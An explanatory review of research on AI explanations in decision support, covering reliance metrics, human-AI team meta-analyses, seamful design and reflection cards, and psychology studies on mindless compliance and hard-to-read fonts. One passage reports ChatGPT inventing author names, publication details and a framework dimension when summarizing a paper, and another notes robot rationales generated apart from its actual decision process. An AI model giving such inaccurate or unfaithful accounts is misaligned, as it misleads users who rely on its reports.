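# Revealing and concealing information in AI explanations to prompt reflection

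## What problem are these explanations meant to solve, and how is success measured?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Much of it concerns decision support, in which a system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. Some researchers propose explanations that deliberately show what helps a person understand the system and hide what distracts, so that the person stops to think before accepting the answer. A leading example is the interactive counterfactual explanation, an interface in which the user changes a case, or answers a what-if question about it, and sees how the system's output changes.

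Suppose someone choosing a hotel reads a glowing review, which a tool on the website labels "fake". That label is the tool's recommendation. The tool also highlights the words that weighed most toward the label, and these highlights are its explanation. The reader then decides whether to believe the review. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this AI-advised decision making, in which an AI recommends an answer for a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person decides based on the recommendation, any explanation and the case itself. Doctors, lenders and judges use AI in the same way with far more at stake.

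### Why researchers expected explanations to help

A hotel guest who sees only a label can either always trust the tool or always ignore it. An explanation seems to let the guest judge each label separately. If the highlighted words look like poor grounds for calling a review fake, the guest can discard the label, and otherwise keep it. The guest would then catch the tool's errors as they occur.

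Highlights of this kind are a form of feature importance, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes how one popular method, LIME, produces them. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula that approximates the model for similar cases, using the formula's weights as the explanation.

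In experiments, explanations helped users less than the reasoning suggests. Liao and Varshney describe a study in which participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and feature-importance information made them worse at noticing the model's mistakes. In another study, on a nutrition recommender, placebo explanations with no useful content produced about as much trust as real ones. This suggests that some of an explanation's effect comes from its mere presence. Trust is an attitude, though, so the result does not by itself show that people accepted more bad advice.

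Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Working out whether a maze has a path to the exit is slow, for example, but if the AI draws the path, anyone can check it in seconds. Highlighting words in a hotel review doesn't allow this kind of check, because knowing that "luxury" weighed heavily doesn't show whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people with AI explanations failed to beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In five they succeeded, and all five used explanations that allowed checking. In the other three they also succeeded, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern fits these published results well but has not yet been shown to predict new ones. If it holds, it limits what any redesign can achieve,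 because hiding half of an explanation will not make an uncheckable answer checkable.

### How people with AI compare with either one alone

Those 29 results were judged by complementary performance, which means that a person with AI help scores higher than either the person or the AI alone. A weaker standard requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it. That standard makes sense where law or ethics requires a human decision. Where nothing requires one, a team that does worse than the AI alone raises the question of what the person adds.

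Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the evidence on both standards in a meta-analysis. They drew 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. The combination did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) on tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as the hotel guest does.

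Showing participants an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. That advice goes further than the finding, because the analysis compares different experiments and treats all kinds of explanation as one category. Results also varied greatly between studies, so the average could be near zero because some designs help and others harm.

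Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the algorithm. This is a problem for attempts to improve decisions by making people think harder, because people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little knowledge to draw on.

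Such knowledge can grow with practice, but most of these experiments gave participants no chance to develop it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded which ones told participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten did so in any condition. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

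The contrast rests on 24 effect sizes with feedback and 148 without, and the positive estimate is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory than in everyday life, where a hotel guest, for example, almost never finds out whether a review was fake.

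Explanations should also be tested against the AI's recommendation alone, since the recommendation by itself already improves most people's accuracy. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), it is still unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction itself or mainly change how confident users feel. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction scored higher than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

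### Two ways to misuse a recommendation

Accuracy alone does not reveal how people arrived at it, so researchers also count how they treat the recommendations. Someone can go wrong by accepting a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. Research on automation has long paired these failures: Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the pair to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. The current names are overreliance and underreliance, and both refer to what people do, whatever they feel about the system:

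- Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

An invented example shows how the two rates combine. The review tool labels 100 reviews as genuine or fake, and 80 of its labels are right. The same user works with two versions of the tool. One gives a plain explanation. The other adds cognitive friction, which is effort or interruption that designers build into an interface to make the user think before acting.

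| | Plain explanation | Added friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Right labels rejected (of 80) | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Overreliance | 14/20 = 70% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 70 + 12 = 82 |

A fall in overreliance alone does not show that decisions improved. With only two options, rejecting a wrong label always produces the right answer, so the correct decisions are the right labels accepted plus the wrong labels rejected. Friction cut overreliance from 70% to 40% but raised underreliance from 5% to 12.5%. The user caught six more wrong labels but also rejected six more right ones, so accuracy did not change.

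The friction may still have had an effect. If the user had rejected twelve more labels at random, about two of them would have been wrong and ten right, and accuracy would have dropped to about 74%. This user picked out doubtful cases far better than chance, but not well enough to improve accuracy.

For an AI with accuracy *a*, overreliance *o* and underreliance *u*, the general formula in a two-option task is:

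accuracy of final decisions = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Because right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one in the example, a rise of one percentage point in underreliance lowers accuracy as much as a rise of four points in overreliance. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is nineteen to one. The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for friction to improve overall accuracy. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but a hospital that fears a missed tumour far more than an unnecessary scan might accept the trade-off in the table.

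*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found something close to this trade-off in an experiment that compared several roles for an AI, including a devil's advocate and a recommender that stated its answer directly. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance whether the AI performed well or badly. The recommender did the reverse. Experimenters can easily miss such a trade-off because many report only one side of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance.

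The opposite mistake is to look only at accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people accept more of a good AI's recommendations. The same acceptance rate can also produce very different accuracy. In one of their examples, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The person's accuracy is 100% if those are the seven correct recommendations, but 40% if they include all three wrong ones.

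These outcomes differ in the quality of the overrides, the cases in which a person goes against the AI. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and their shared answer stands whenever they agree, the combination beats both of them if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the table, the user made 10 overrides with the plain explanation, 6 of them right, and 22 with friction, 12 of them right. Right overrides outnumber wrong ones by two in each case, so both versions score 82 against the AI's 80.

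Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical datasets, some of which used simulated AI. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three datasets, clinicians with AI did better than either alone. In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time and radiologists alone 76%, but radiologists with AI reached only 77%, because when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis, they were wrong 238 times and right 202 times. In the three datasets where the combination did better, clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

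A deeper objection to the usual reliance measures is that they depend on hindsight. If the AI is right nine times in ten on some kind of case and the user knows nothing else, accepting every time is sensible, yet each accepted error counts as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would do so, given the same information. This lets them split a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

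Separating the two losses matters for friction because they may need different remedies. Simply telling people how accurate the AI is might correct their overall level of reliance. Discrimination depends on how well they judge each case, so any benefit from extra thought would have to appear here. The method has a practical drawback, which is that people must answer every case before seeing the AI's answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may anchor on their first answer.

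Readers also need to check which denominator a published rate uses. The formulas above divide by the number of all wrong recommendations or all right ones, but Raees and Papangelis list versions that divide by the number of cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. The same behavior can therefore give an overreliance rate of 40% under one definition and a quite different rate under the other.

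### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the case for friction

The most common explanation in this literature for why people accept bad recommendations draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode that relies on mental shortcuts (System 1) and a slow, analytical mode (System 2). Because System 2 takes effort, people often rely on System 1 even when a question needs careful analysis. Many psychologists now dispute how sharply the two modes can be separated, but this outline is enough to follow the proposals.

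Under this theory, the hotel guest may never scrutinize the highlights as their designers intended. Liao and Varshney argue that XAI methods tacitly assume people will attend to every part of an explanation, when in practice they often rely on a quick impression. The reader may take the fact that the tool gives reasons as a sign of competence. That would explain the placebo result, though Liao and Varshney consider it an open question which shortcuts explanations trigger.

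People also differ in how readily they make the effort. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. It describes how much someone enjoys and seeks out demanding thought, which is more about motivation than ability. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people who score low on it are more likely to overrely on AI. Liao and Varshney describe a study in which people labelled examples to train a model, and adding explanations made the low scorers less satisfied. A design that demands more thought could therefore suit people who already enjoy thinking but irritate those most likely to overrely on AI.

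If people accept an AI's errors because they do not stop to examine them, designers can try to prompt reflective thinking, a slow and effortful examination of the grounds for a judgement. One way is cognitive forcing, which requires users to take a mental step, such as giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Another is selective disclosure, which leaves something out of the explanation for the user to work out.

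The argument for selective disclosure depends on three claims. First, selective disclosure must cause friction, which means users have to notice the gap and feel it as work, though they might overlook it. Second, the friction must cause reflection, so that users examine the case instead of getting annoyed or habitually rejecting the AI's advice. Third, the reflection must improve decisions, which requires users to know enough to find the AI's errors and to catch more wrong answers than they reject right ones.

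## What has been proposed, and what would be shown and hidden?

The idea of revealing some of a system's workings and concealing others comes from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into everyday objects and places. Mark Weiser, who set out the field's vision at the research center Xerox PARC, wanted these computers to be invisible, meaning that people could use them without thinking about them. A driver, for instance, never thinks about the 20 or 30 electric motors in a car. Technology companies and research funders turned this into a demand for seamless systems, in which users never notice where one device or network ends and another begins.

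Weiser thought seamlessness was a misguided goal. In talks in 1994 and 1995, he argued for "seamful" systems with "beautiful seams", as Chalmers and MacColl recount in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003). Making tools fit together smoothly usually meant reducing them to what they had in common, and he wanted each tool to keep its own character.

Chalmers and MacColl adopted the word for a more practical problem, the limits and uncertainties people meet when using a technology. A mobile phone shows some of these and hides others. Its bars show signal strength, so a caller with one bar can walk to the window for a better signal. The phone does not normally show which network cell it is using or when it switches to another, because few callers could act on that information.

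Chalmers and MacColl's own system let a visitor carrying a handheld computer through a Glasgow exhibition share the visit with two people online. Ultrasonic sensors tracked the visitor, but half of the readings were off by more than half a meter and one in twenty by more than 1.8 meters. The online map hid this error by drawing the visitor as an exact point, which jumped by up to two meters. Users soon realized that the point was less precise than it looked, and Chalmers and MacColl concluded that a shaded area might have worked better.

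A colleague of Chalmers and MacColl listed four ways to handle such uncertainty: show only what is certain, show everything as if it were certain, present the uncertainty openly, or exploit it. Chalmers and MacColl were mostly working on presenting it openly, including with maps of signal strength, but they were also considering displays that exploit it to make users "pause or reflect".

The standard example today is a map of uneven WiFi coverage. Someone who can see that the signal is weak in the back bedroom will take a video call in the kitchen. The map shows the one imperfection the person can work around and hides the other details of how the network works. It helps by supplying a missing fact rather than by making the person pause to think, and later proposals for AI mix these two kinds of help.

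Inman and Ribes reviewed this literature in 2019 and described seamful design as strategic revelation and concealment. In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) take from that review that seamful design complements seamless design rather than competing with it, and that designers have to decide how and when to reveal something as well as what to reveal.

Other writers had objected to seamlessness on broader grounds. Ratto (2007), in *Ethics of Seamless infrastructures*, argued that it encourages people to be passive and disengaged from their own actions. Vertesi (2014), in *Seamful Spaces*, drew on six years of fieldwork with two scattered teams of scientists, who worked creatively across the joins between systems that did not fit together. Many users of everyday online services do not know how the underlying algorithms work or even that they exist. Eslami and Karahalios (2019),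 in *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, therefore proposed building seams into the interface to prompt people to engage with these algorithms.

### The robot that recited numbers

The proposal for AI explanations grew out of an experiment that Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and others first posted in 2021. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, asked participants to imagine that they were space explorers trapped under a dome, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots, some successful and some not. All three robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

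- One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language.
- One announced each move without a reason, as in "I will move right".
- One recited numbers with no labels. These were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring.

A Q-value can show that the robot rates one move above another, but not why. Participants didn't know even that, because nobody told them what the numbers represented or which move each number belonged to.

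The researchers recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Each person ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing the person would be to give them a second chance after a failure. Participants also explained every ranking in writing.

The number robot ranked last overall. With both groups pooled, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the robot that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the announcing robot as for the number robot. The AI students, however, judged the number robot more intelligent than the announcing robot, although they found it harder to understand. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the number robot on the four other qualities, but their intelligence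 rankings showed no clear difference between any of the robots.

The written answers suggest why. AI students took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm at work. One wrote that math had "an aura of intelligence", and others thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot later, though they could not interpret them now. Some of the online workers also inferred intelligence, but from their own confusion: "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers and report it in both groups.

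"Faith" is a strong word for these results. Participants didn't accept or reject recommendations, so the study didn't measure overreliance. The number robot ranked above only one other robot, only for intelligence, and only among the AI students, who ranked the robot that gave reasons higher. For the online workers, the claim rests on what some of them wrote. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups may also have differed in ways besides their knowledge of AI, such as general familiarity with technology.

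The experiment does show that presentation alone changed how capable a robot seemed, since the moves were identical. This applies to the popular robot too, because a separate language system, trained to produce plausible human-sounding rationales, wrote its reasons, and they did not affect its choice of moves. If people were wrong to infer intelligence from a string of numbers, they were also wrong to infer it from fluent sentences.

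### The 2021 proposal

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, used this experiment to argue that explanations should be designed to make users more resistant to being misled. They had shown the numbers in good faith, for transparency, and some participants still drew the wrong conclusion from them. Ehsan and Riedl called such unintended harms explainability pitfalls, to distinguish them from deliberate deception. They expect that designers will never eliminate these pitfalls, because nobody yet knows enough to predict which explanation will mislead whom.

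Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanations should require some effort, so that people reflect on them instead of simply accepting them. They cite the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people tend to accept an explanation without conscious attention when nothing about it requires effort. To prompt that effort, Ehsan and Riedl propose seamful explanations, which reveal information that helps people understand the system and conceal information that distracts them. Users who see a system's imperfections as well as its strengths would experience "useful cognitive friction" and think more slowly.

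Ehsan and Riedl give only one concrete example, the interactive counterfactual explanation. They ask what would have happened if the AI students had been able to explore what-if scenarios with the Q-values. A student might have moved a boulder into the robot's path and watched the value of going right fall. This would have connected a number to something in the scene, which a static list of values cannot do. Ehsan and Riedl expect that users would see how much the system's decisions vary with the circumstances, and that comparing cases would prompt them to think deliberately.

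The four-page paper argues for its remedy but does not test it. Ehsan and Riedl say only that counterfactuals "can potentially" help people avoid the pitfalls. They also do not specify how a designer should recognize a distraction, and the robot study suggests that this would be hard. The AI students regarded the numbers as useful diagnostic information, while many online workers found them impenetrable. Hiding the numbers would probably have protected both groups from a false impression, but at least a few students had correctly worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and they would have lost that insight.

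The what-if example also doesn't settle whether an explanation would work by informing people or by slowing them down, because moving the boulder does both. If students then made better judgments about the robot, it might be because they had learned what the numbers meant, in which case a simple label could have helped them as much without slowing them down.

### From a breakdown to a notice on the screen

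A year later, Ehsan and colleagues proposed Seamful XAI, a procedure for deciding what to reveal. It defines "seam" more narrowly, as a mismatch between what designers assumed when they built an AI system and the conditions in which people use it. They developed their main example with loan officers who had used automated lending systems.

Nadia is a senior loan officer. Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, applies for a loan, and the bank's AI system recommends rejecting him. Nadia checks the explanation, which lists the features that mattered most, and finds nothing wrong with it. It doesn't show that the system was last updated in 2020 and still applies that year's limit of three active loans per applicant. A change in regulation raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known about the mismatch, she could have sent the application for manual review.

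The explanation Nadia saw may have been an accurate account of the model. But the model was out of date, and even a fully accurate description of its reasoning would not include a regulation it had never been given. Ehsan and colleagues describe this as the difference between explaining why the AI did something and explaining why it could not take something into account.

Nadia needs this information before she decides, so someone has to anticipate the mismatch. The procedure has three steps, and designers, engineers, managers and the system's users can take part.

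**Imagine breakdowns.** The team asks what could go wrong once people start using the system. It is supposed to consider varied users rather than an ideal one, so it also considers Marco, a junior loan officer who might be slower than Nadia to suspect a mistake. Officers might, for example, come to rely on the system too much and approve its errors.

To **find and write down the seams**, the team then asks what it could do to make the breakdown happen. The question comes from a method that engineers use in high-risk fields such as nuclear power. Trying to cause a failure makes people think about its mechanisms instead of jumping to solutions, as they tend to do when trying to prevent one. For example, a team could bring about the rejection of a customer like Ahmed by leaving the model as it is while the regulations change.

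The team looks for such causes at each of six stages in the system's life cycle: data collection, training, testing, user input, use of the output, and updates and maintenance. The loan limit belongs to the last stage. Locating a seam this way also shows who might be able to repair it. For example, a data scientist who hears about a problem in deployment can sometimes remove its cause during training.

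Each seam is then written as a gap between expectation and reality. In Ahmed's case, the designers expected the system's lending rules to match current regulation, but the regulation changed after the last update. Participants in the study described below found this wording the hardest part of the exercise, because spotting a mismatch is easier than phrasing it so that a busy loan officer can use it.

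**Choose what to show.** The chosen seams go onto a "reflection card", a panel that designers can place in the interface beside the recommendation. Space on the card is scarce, and a seam earns a place only if it serves at least one of three goals:

- *Actionability*: it helps the user take an informed action on the recommendation, such as asking a colleague to check it.
- *Contestability*: it gives the user grounds for saying no to the AI.
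- *Appropriation*: it helps the user adapt the output in a way the designers did not plan.

The team may hide a seam that serves none of these goals. If too many seams qualify, it can rank them by how many goals each serves. The loan limit qualifies easily, because it gives Nadia both a reason to dispute the rejection and something to do about it.

This procedure supplies the criterion that the 2021 proposal lacked, since whether a detail counts as a distraction depends on what the user could do with it. But the designers make that judgment for the user in advance, and they may hide a real defect in the system. A team selling a product has an incentive to treat certain defects as distractions, though whether that amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

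The card is also more like the WiFi map than a device for slowing people down. Once Nadia knows that the limit is five, she can count Ahmed's loans and doesn't need to reflect at length. In Fok and Weld's terms, the card has made one kind of error easy to verify. If Seamful XAI improves decisions, it might do so without any of the extra thinking intended in the 2021 paper.

### The study with 43 participants

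Ehsan and colleagues tried out the procedure with 43 people in individual video sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Most were professionals who build, design, govern or study AI systems, including product managers, data scientists and researchers. Five were loan officers. Only one participant already knew about seamful design.

Each participant first watched a video about the lending scenario, the idea of seams and why seams can help users. After a worked example, participants went through the three steps themselves on a shared virtual whiteboard, starting from four sample breakdowns and some sample seams. They then applied the idea to a product from their own field and discussed how well the process worked. The researchers coded almost 47 hours of recordings for recurring themes.

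Every participant wrote at least one seam. Together they wrote 85, of which they chose to reveal 47 and leave out 38. Thirty-five of the revealed seams came from the three stages after deployment, which explanations of a model's reasoning do not cover. The breakdown participants chose most often, 17 times, was overreliance and the loss of skill that may follow from it.

Participants gave examples from outside lending. One described an algorithm for allocating international aid. Its designers had removed race from the data to make it fair, but the model still discriminated through ZIP codes. Others discussed a system for planning radiation treatment that was trained on data from North American patients. Doctors in South Asia often give fewer, larger doses because machines break down and the power fails. A doctor who knew where the training data came from would have better grounds for rejecting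 or adapting the system's plan.

In the interviews, participants said that seams would expose the AI's blind spots, help users judge when to trust it and give them grounds to challenge it. They also liked the procedure. Several said most methods for anticipating harm leave a team with a long list of worries and no guidance on what to do with them, but this one includes a way to narrow the list.

The study supports the claim that people new to the idea can learn the procedure in under an hour and come up with plausible seams. It did not measure decision accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, and no loan officer reviewed applications with and without a reflection card. Participants predicted that seams would help users calibrate their trust, but they did so after watching a video about why seams are useful, and in conversation with the researchers who devised the method. Ehsan and colleagues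 describe the findings as "formative rather than evaluative" and leave the effects on users to future work.

Whether those seams would help probably depends on how specific they are. The loan limit affects only applicants with more active loans than the old rule allows but no more than the new one does. An officer can check those few applicants and treat the other recommendations as before. Some of the participants' seams are nearly as specific, such as the warning that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict, since an officer could look for conflicts in an applicant's file. Others, such as "skewed data" or "data and model drift", give an officer no way to tell which recommendations to doubt.

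In Guo and colleagues' terms, a vague warning may only lower Nadia's overall reliance on the AI, while a specific seam could help her pick out the bad recommendations. Participants seem to have noticed this problem, because they asked for an estimate of how many decisions each seam affects and for advice on what to do about it. One participant imagined learning that one seam influenced 35% of the AI's decisions and another only 10%. These figures would not identify the individual cases, but they would help a team decide which seams to include on the card.

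A good test would therefore need both applications that the seam affects and applications that it doesn't. All officers would see the same recommendations and feature lists, and half would also see the card. If the card works as intended, overreliance should decrease on the affected applications while underreliance stays the same on the rest. To test whether reflection contributes to the effect, the experiment would need a third group that gets the same fact in a form that demands no effort, such as a flag on Ahmed's application reading "four active loans, current limit five".

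The participants also expected organizational problems. One asked who would prevail when a product team's market plans conflict with an ethics team's concerns, and several thought the teams should agree on their goals before choosing seams. Another pointed out that many companies already document their systems' limitations, and that these documents, which users rarely see, are an easy source of seams.

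### The restatement for large language models

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It begins with an experiment in which Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarize one of their papers. ChatGPT invented author names and publication details, and added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had only two. Ehsan, the paper's first author and an expert in explainable AI, almost missed this last error and had no way to find out why ChatGPT had made it.

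Ehsan and Riedl conclude that explaining such a system by showing its internal workings is no longer a realistic goal for most users. The companies that run the best-known chatbots do not let outsiders inspect the models. Even with access, a high-school student who wants help with homework could not use knowledge of what activates a particular artificial neuron. The same is true for models whose weights anyone can download, although outsiders can inspect those.

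They suggest three other routes. The first is to show how other people have dealt with the system's recommendations. A salesperson using a pricing tool might see that more than 65% of colleagues rejected its suggestions, and that a director once sold the product at a loss because the pandemic had cut the client's budget. The second is to probe the model from outside by breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets these wrong, the user has reason to doubt its main answer. The third is Seamful XAI, which needs no access to the model because seams lie in the relation between a system and its surroundings.

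That is an advantage with a closed chatbot, but the procedure fits a lending system better. A bank knows who its loan officers are, what they decide and which regulations apply, so a team there can compare expectations with reality. People use a chatbot for homework, medical questions and code, so its developers cannot list the assumptions behind every use. Ehsan and colleagues conceded in *Seamful XAI* that teams working on large-scale models might not be able to foresee every breakdown before release. They proposed repeating the exercise after deployment, perhaps every quarter, and adding seams as teams find them.

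The 2024 paper illustrates the idea with the map of WiFi coverage and a system trained on North American data and used in South Asia, but it does not work through a seam specific to language models. For evidence that seams help, it cites the earlier co-design study, whose participants it describes as "43 real-world AI users", although only five were loan officers, the people the cards were meant for.

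## Why might showing less make people think more?

Ehsan and Riedl assume that people accept an explanation because nothing about it makes them pause. Psychologists have other accounts of why people follow bad advice, one based on effort and reward and another on memory. The accounts lead to different conclusions about what a designer should hide.

Suppose someone uses an AI to find the way out of a large maze with four exits. The AI recommends exit B, draws its route there and adds a fact about the history of mazes. A designer could hide:

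- the answer (exit B), at least until the person has tried the maze
- the means of checking the answer (the route)
- irrelevant detail (the historical fact)

Ehsan and Riedl proposed hiding distracting details, such as the historical fact, but other designs withhold the answer or part of the reasoning. Hiding the historical fact gives the person slightly less to read, but if the route is hidden, they have to solve the maze to check the answer.

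### Accepting a reason because it sounds like one

According to the inattention account, people often respond to the form of an explanation and ignore its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this idea at a university copying machine in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

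| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favor | 24% | 24% | 42% |

In Langer and colleagues' study, an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favor was small. They think people were following a script in which a request plus any reason leads to a yes. When the favor was large, an empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, and they took this as a sign that people had started to listen. In their view, people drop the script when going along takes effort or when a message has an unfamiliar form.

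They found a similar pattern by mail. When they sent doctors a pointless questionnaire, 11 of 20 returned it if the cover letter had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, compared with 6 of 19 when it didn't. People chosen from the ordinary phone listings showed no such difference.

Someone who sees a few highlighted words beside every recommendation could be following a script too. People's trust in the nutrition recommender's placebo explanations fits this idea. Leaving something out would break the familiar form and might make the user look more carefully. But if so, the effect should wear off once incomplete explanations also become familiar.

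The evidence from the copier study is weaker than its fame suggests, because each small-favor group had only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, estimates that the empty reason raised agreement to small favors by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of sampling error) of 14. The effect was 33 points larger for small favors than for large ones, but with a standard error of 19, so the true difference could be zero.

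Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), used the same kind of request with different reasons and did not reproduce the pattern. People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

That is a reasonable reply, but a designer would need to know which of the two to expect, and the copier results don't settle this for AI. Granting the large favor took more effort, whereas accepting an AI's recommendation may take one click even when the decision is serious.

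### Making things harder on purpose

Dual-process theory suggests that making a problem feel hard might also get people's attention. If people rely on fast thinking when a problem feels easy, difficulty might switch them to slow thinking. In 2007 Alter and colleagues tested this on 40 Princeton students, using three math problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and students have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font averaged 2.45 correct answers out of three, against 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

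The result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The original difference had come entirely from the widget problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the original comparison group was probably unusually bad at that problem.

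Perhaps extra thought helps only people who are able to solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues checked this in two of the experiments by telling participants afterward that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. The 2,145 people who then got all three right had done equally well on their first attempt with either font, averaging 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Where the researchers recorded times, the hard-to-read font slowed people slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, so an interface can evidently slow people down without making them reason better.

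A missing step in an explanation might give the reader something useful to think about, which a bad font does not. Research on learning offers more support for this kind of obstacle. Psychologists call an obstacle that improves learning a desirable difficulty. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (Geller, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) lists spacing out study sessions, mixing topics and producing information instead of rereading it among the robust examples. A partial explanation also asks the user to produce something. But Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, warns that producing information helps only if the learner's prior knowledge and the available cues make success possible. Nadia, the senior loan officer, might fill in a missing step that her junior colleague Marco could not.

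Leaving gaps for people to fill in is not enough by itself to improve memory. The font Sans Forgetica has gaps in its letters for readers to complete, but Geller and colleagues cite several studies that found no memory benefit. The wider evidence on hard-to-read text and memory is mixed. In Geller and colleagues' first experiments, people who did not expect a test remembered heavily blurred words better than clear ones. However, *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* summarizes Xie and colleagues' meta-analysis of 25 articles, which found no effect on recall (*d* = −0.01).

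These studies also measure what people remember later, but a loan officer has to get today's application right. A loan officer's mistakes harm the customer, whereas mistakes during practice do a student little harm. Overreliance and learning can even increase together.

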